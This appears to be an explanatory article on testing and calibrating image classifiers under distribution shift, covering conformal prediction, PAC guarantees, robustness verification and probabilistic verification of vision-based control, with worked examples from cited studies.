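Calibration and testing both assume that future images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Suppose a program fails on 2% of daytime photographs and 20% of night photographs. If 10% of the labelled photographs were taken at night, the overall failure rate is 3.8%. If the share of night photographs rises to 40% in winter, the failure rate becomes 9.2%, although the network is no worse at either kind of photograph. A guarantee obtained in summer that the failure rate is at most 5% would no longer hold.

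The change can also bring in images unlike any in the calibration set. Correia and Louizos measured the effect in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), using ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise and fog, at five levels of severity. With a threshold calibrated for 90% coverage, the prediction sets contained the true label for 79% of images at the mildest level and 30% at the most severe.

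The average set size grew only from 2.7 labels at the mildest level to 3.3 at the most severe. An engineer who monitored only set size, which can be measured without knowing the correct labels, would hardly have noticed that most of the sets were wrong.

### From cars to bikes

Bastani suggests continuing to test the program while it is in use. The system collects labelled examples and, once it has enough, repeats the verification or chooses new thresholds. It discards old examples because they may no longer resemble current inputs.

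He tried this with the ImageNet program that runs AlexNet before ResNet-152, this time looking for vehicles. AlexNet must forward at least 95% of the images that ResNet-152 would report. To check this, the monitor also runs ResNet-152 on about one input in 100 and uses its answer as the label.

To simulate a change in the images, Bastani took two groups from the broad category "car" (which also includes buses): passenger cars, and bikes, including motorbikes. On passenger cars, both the recall and the running time passed the check. On bikes, the recall failed but the running time passed, having fallen because AlexNet was discarding many images it should have forwarded.

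A change in the mix of familiar images can cause this failure. Bikes account for 6 of the 21 ImageNet labels in the category. If every label is equally common, a program that misses 17.5% of bikes and no other vehicles has a miss rate of 5% for the category, but that rate rises to 17.5% when every vehicle is a bike.

This monitor would not detect ResNet-152's mistakes, since ResNet-152 supplies the labels. The drop in running time was a sign of trouble, but the check only tested whether the program had become too slow. A lower limit on running time could have raised an alarm without any labels.

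Failing the check also doesn't prove that the miss rate is above 5%. ImageNet has 50 validation images per label and Bastani kept half of them for testing, so each group should have had about 150 images. At ε = δ = 0.05, passing the check requires at most two misses in 150. It takes at least 13 misses to conclude with the same confidence that the miss rate exceeds 5%. A result of 3 to 12 misses supports neither conclusion.

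In actual use, the monitor would also be slow, because it needs at least 59 images that ResNet-152 reports as vehicles before it can approve the program. If one image in 50 shows a vehicle and the monitor checks one image in 100, collecting those 59 takes about 295,000 images. Each repeated check also carries its own risk δ of wrongly approving the program.

### Calibrating for a known change

If an engineer knows how the mix of images has changed, she can give more weight to the calibration images that have become more common. The weight of an image x is

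w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p(x) is how common such images are in the calibration set's distribution and q(x) is how common they are in use. In the winter example, night photographs get a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and daytime photographs get 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67.

*Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) sets out the standard method, which goes back to work by Tibshirani and colleagues in 2019. For a new image x, each calibration image xᵢ gets the share

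w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)).

The threshold c is the smallest value for which the calibration images with z ≤ c have a total share of at least 1 − ε. If the total share of all calibration images is less than 1 − ε, c is infinite and the prediction set contains every label.

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration images, 100 of them taken at night, and ε = 0.05. Ordinary split conformal prediction allows 49 errors on any of the images. If all 49 were on night images, the program would fail on roughly half of night photographs, or about 20% of all photographs in winter. With weights, the total weight of the errors can be at most about 46 when the new photograph is taken at night. This allows, for example, ten errors on night images and nine on day images.

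The method assumes, first, that the labels for a given image have the same probabilities in calibration and in use, which statisticians call covariate shift. A scrawl that is usually a 1 in one country and a 7 in another violates this. The second assumption, which *KMM-CP* (2026) includes in its statement of the coverage theorem, is that every kind of image met in use can also occur in calibration. If the engineer calibrates only on photographs taken by day, no choice of weights makes them informative about images taken at night.

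Sometimes the frequency of the labels changes, while the images with each label look the same as before. Going from a mixture of vehicles to bikes alone is an example. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) covers this case, which needs only one weight per label.

### The price of a PAC guarantee

The weighted threshold guarantees coverage on average over calibration sets. Park and colleagues use rejection sampling to get a PAC guarantee. They keep each calibration image with probability w(x)/b, where b is the largest weight. The images they keep are an independent sample from the new distribution, so the binomial rule applies to them.

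In the winter example, b = 4. The method keeps all 100 night photographs and about 150 of the 900 daytime ones, so night photographs make up the required 40%. With only about 250 images left, the rule at ε = δ = 0.05 permits six errors (2.4%), compared with 38 (3.8%) for the original 1,000.

A small group of heavily weighted inputs can make this much worse. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, gives an example in which a few inputs have a weight of about 21 and the rest about 0.99. Because the weights must average 1, the first group makes up only about 0.05% of the calibration distribution. Yet a bound that scales with the largest weight is as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. Rejection sampling would keep about 48 of 1,000 images, fewer than the 59 the binomial rule needs. Pournaderi's method keeps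 the weighted threshold but sets a stricter target level, and the paper compares it with rejection sampling to find when each gives narrower sets.

### Estimating the weights

Engineers usually have to estimate the weights, and they commonly do this by training a second classifier to tell the old images from the new ones. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) also uses this method. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of old and new images and gives an image an 80% chance of being new, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The new images don't need labels. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant makes no difference, because only their shares of the total are used.

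The estimated weights can be wrong, but the usual guarantee assumes they are exact. Park and colleagues use an interval for each weight and choose a threshold that is safe for every combination of weights within the intervals. On nine changes built from the ImageNet and DomainNet image collections, their method kept the error rate within its limit, while earlier methods did not. The intervals depend on assumptions about how smoothly the distributions vary. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) instead proves limits on the actual failure rate that depend on how wrong the weights are.

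Correia and Louizos tested estimated weights on ImageNet-C and on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife camera photographs. They used 300 labelled calibration images and 300 unlabelled images from the new setting, with a target coverage of 90%. The table shows coverage, with the average number of labels per set in brackets.

| Threshold | ImageNet-C, mildest | ImageNet-C, medium | ImageNet-C, most severe | iWildCam |
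|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 78.7% (2.7) | 58.7% (3.3) | 29.8% (3.3) | 79.6% (24.4) |
| Estimated weights | 84.0% (5.3) | 71.7% (12.7) | 48.2% (29.4) | 80.3% (25.8) |
| Optimal transport | 94.8% (29.4) | 93.5% (123.3) | 84.0% (265.5) | 88.2% (46.2) |
| Best possible | 89.8% (10.7) | 89.9% (80.1) | 89.7% (338.6) | 90.0% (51.6) |

The estimated weights recovered only part of the lost coverage on ImageNet-C and almost none on iWildCam. This is unsurprising for severe corruption, since a set of clean photographs contains nothing like an extremely noisy image.

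Correia and Louizos's own method, optimal transport, does better. For each new image, they know the score of every label but not which label is true. They take the score of a label drawn at random, as if the network's output were uninformative, and the score of a label drawn from the network's probabilities, as if those were correct. The true label's scores usually lie between these two extremes, so the method weights the calibration images to bring their scores close to both. It doesn't guarantee 90% coverage, and the researchers warn that it can reduce coverage when the images have changed little or not at all.

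The last row shows what calibration with labelled images from the new setting could achieve. At the most severe level, 90% coverage requires sets of about 339 of the 1,000 labels. With a correct threshold, the sets would contain the correct label at the stated rate, but they would be so large that the program would be almost useless until someone improved the network.

### Every small alteration of one image

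A guarantee over random images allows some failures without identifying them, and someone who alters images on purpose can look for those failures. Robustness verification therefore tries to prove, for one image at a time, that no sufficiently small alteration changes the answer. It needs no calibration set or assumption about the distribution of images.

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, do this for systems that reason with a network's probabilities. Their digit adder doesn't pick one label per digit. It computes a probability for each possible sum from the probabilities of all the combinations that produce it. For a given list of images, the method bounds

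the lowest and the highest probability of each sum,

over all alterations that change no pixel by more than a radius r. The system is robust on that list if the lowest probability of the right sum is above the highest probability of every other sum.

The method translates the logical rules into additions, subtractions and multiplications. It then attaches these to the network's output and passes intervals through the whole calculation, from pixels to final probabilities. The approach resembles the interval method of Ramalingam and colleagues, except that the intervals start at the pixels and hold with certainty.

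The intervals can again become too wide when the same probability appears in the calculation more than once. In the worst case, finding exact limits for the logical part would require checking every combination of lower and upper ends, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional network output.

On MNIST, with r = 0.001, the calculation with the shortcut proves almost as many lists robust as the one without it. The table shows the share for each. Both use intervals for the network and differ only in the logical part.

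| Digits in the list | Intervals throughout | Exact limits for the logical part |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

Most of the decline comes from the length of the list. If the digits are independent, a rate of 90.6% for pairs corresponds to about 95.2% for single digits and 78.1% for five digits, which is close to the result with exact limits. The remaining lists aren't necessarily vulnerable. The classifier misreads some even without an alteration, since it is right on 98% of digits, and for others the intervals may be too wide to prove anything.

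The radius of 0.001 is tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so the result covers only changes too small for such an image to store.

The second task uses 3,143 frames from dashcam videos. One network detects red lights and cars in front, and another decides whether to brake or accelerate. The rule is that the vehicle must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. Suppose the networks give probabilities of 0.6 for a red light, 0.8 for a car in front and 0.7 for braking. The vehicle obeys the rule if it brakes, or if it accelerates with neither obstacle present, so the probability is

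0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724.

A frame is robust if this probability stays above 0.5 for every permitted alteration. Manginas and colleagues proved this for 96.8% of test frames at a radius of 0.00001 and for 82.6% at 0.0001, but for none at 0.001. They expect networks trained for verification to be robust to larger alterations. The check took about 0.09 seconds per frame, while an exact verifier took 314 seconds for a single MNIST digit, even without the addition.

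The driving result concerns only whether the two networks agree. If one misses a red light and the other accelerates the car, the system may satisfy the rule and still drive through the light.

One can combine a robustness check with a random sample. In the three-digit test, the method proved about 2,870 of 3,333 lists robust. The binomial bound gives 95% confidence that the program adds at least 85% of similar lists correctly under every alteration within the radius. As with any other test, this result no longer applies when the program receives a different kind of list.

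### Programs that act on what they see

When a program steers a vehicle, its output affects which images the camera records next. If the program misjudges a bend, the following images show the road from an unusual angle, and the network may be even less reliable on them. So a failure rate measured on independent photographs isn't enough to work out how often a whole journey will end badly.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, model the whole loop from image to estimated position, action and new position. Their method has three steps:

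1. Divide the possible states, such as positions and speeds, into small tiles. Collect many images or sensor readings at each tile and count how often the network makes each possible estimate. The Clopper-Pearson method turns each count into an interval for the probability of that estimate.
2. Build a model of all the ways the system can move from tile to tile, given these intervals. A standard program called a model checker then finds the lowest probability of success that the intervals allow.
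3. In a new environment, collect new data and calculate how probable it is that the new estimate probabilities still lie within the old intervals.

The first two steps give a guarantee with the same two levels as a PAC guarantee:

P( P(a run succeeds) ≥ 1 − β ) ≥ 1 − α.

The outer probability is over the data used to build the intervals, so α corresponds to the calibration risk and β to the error level. Successive images no longer need to be independent, but the network's errors must be independent once the state is known. A dirty lens that distorts every image in a run would violate this assumption.

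The calculation also seems to use too large an α. The algorithm divides α among the possible estimates at one tile but not among the tiles. To guarantee 576 tiles at once using the union bound, it would also have to divide α by 576.

The first test was a simulation without images. A vehicle had to reach a target within 100 steps, and random noise disturbed its estimate of the target's position. The model guaranteed success in at least 58% of runs, but every simulated run succeeded. In a separate comparison, reducing the tile width from 0.8 to 0.75 units raised the guaranteed probability from 6.7% to 69.5%.

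The second test, called mountain car, did use images. A network estimates a car's position from a noisy picture, and a controller tries to get the car up a hill within 200 steps. Peper and colleagues mention two starting states from which the model guaranteed a 99.91% chance of success. Both are easy cases because the car is already near the goal and moving at or close to its top speed. Building the model took about five minutes, and the researchers name the model's size as the main limitation of the method.

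The researchers tested the third step in the simulation by adding a constant error to the position estimates. In ten shifted environments, the success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the calculated probability that the old intervals still applied was zero each time. In four data sets from the unchanged environment, that probability was between 65% and 78%. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they couldn't tell whether these lay outside the model, so the test covers only clear cases.

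The probabilities in this test are medians over all tiles. The researchers prefer medians because tiles with little data would otherwise dominate the result. But a median can look good even if the network fails completely on a third of the tiles. The formal guarantee for a new environment uses the worst tile instead.

Another way to test such a system is to treat each complete run as one example. In the unchanged simulation, 1,000 runs without a failure gave a 99% confidence interval for the success rate from 99.47% to 100%, far above the model's guarantee of 58%. Whole-run testing requires complete runs in the environment where the system will operate, and new runs for each new controller. With the model, engineers can reuse the data about the network's estimates when only the controller changes, and they can find that a design is unsafe without crashing a vehicle.
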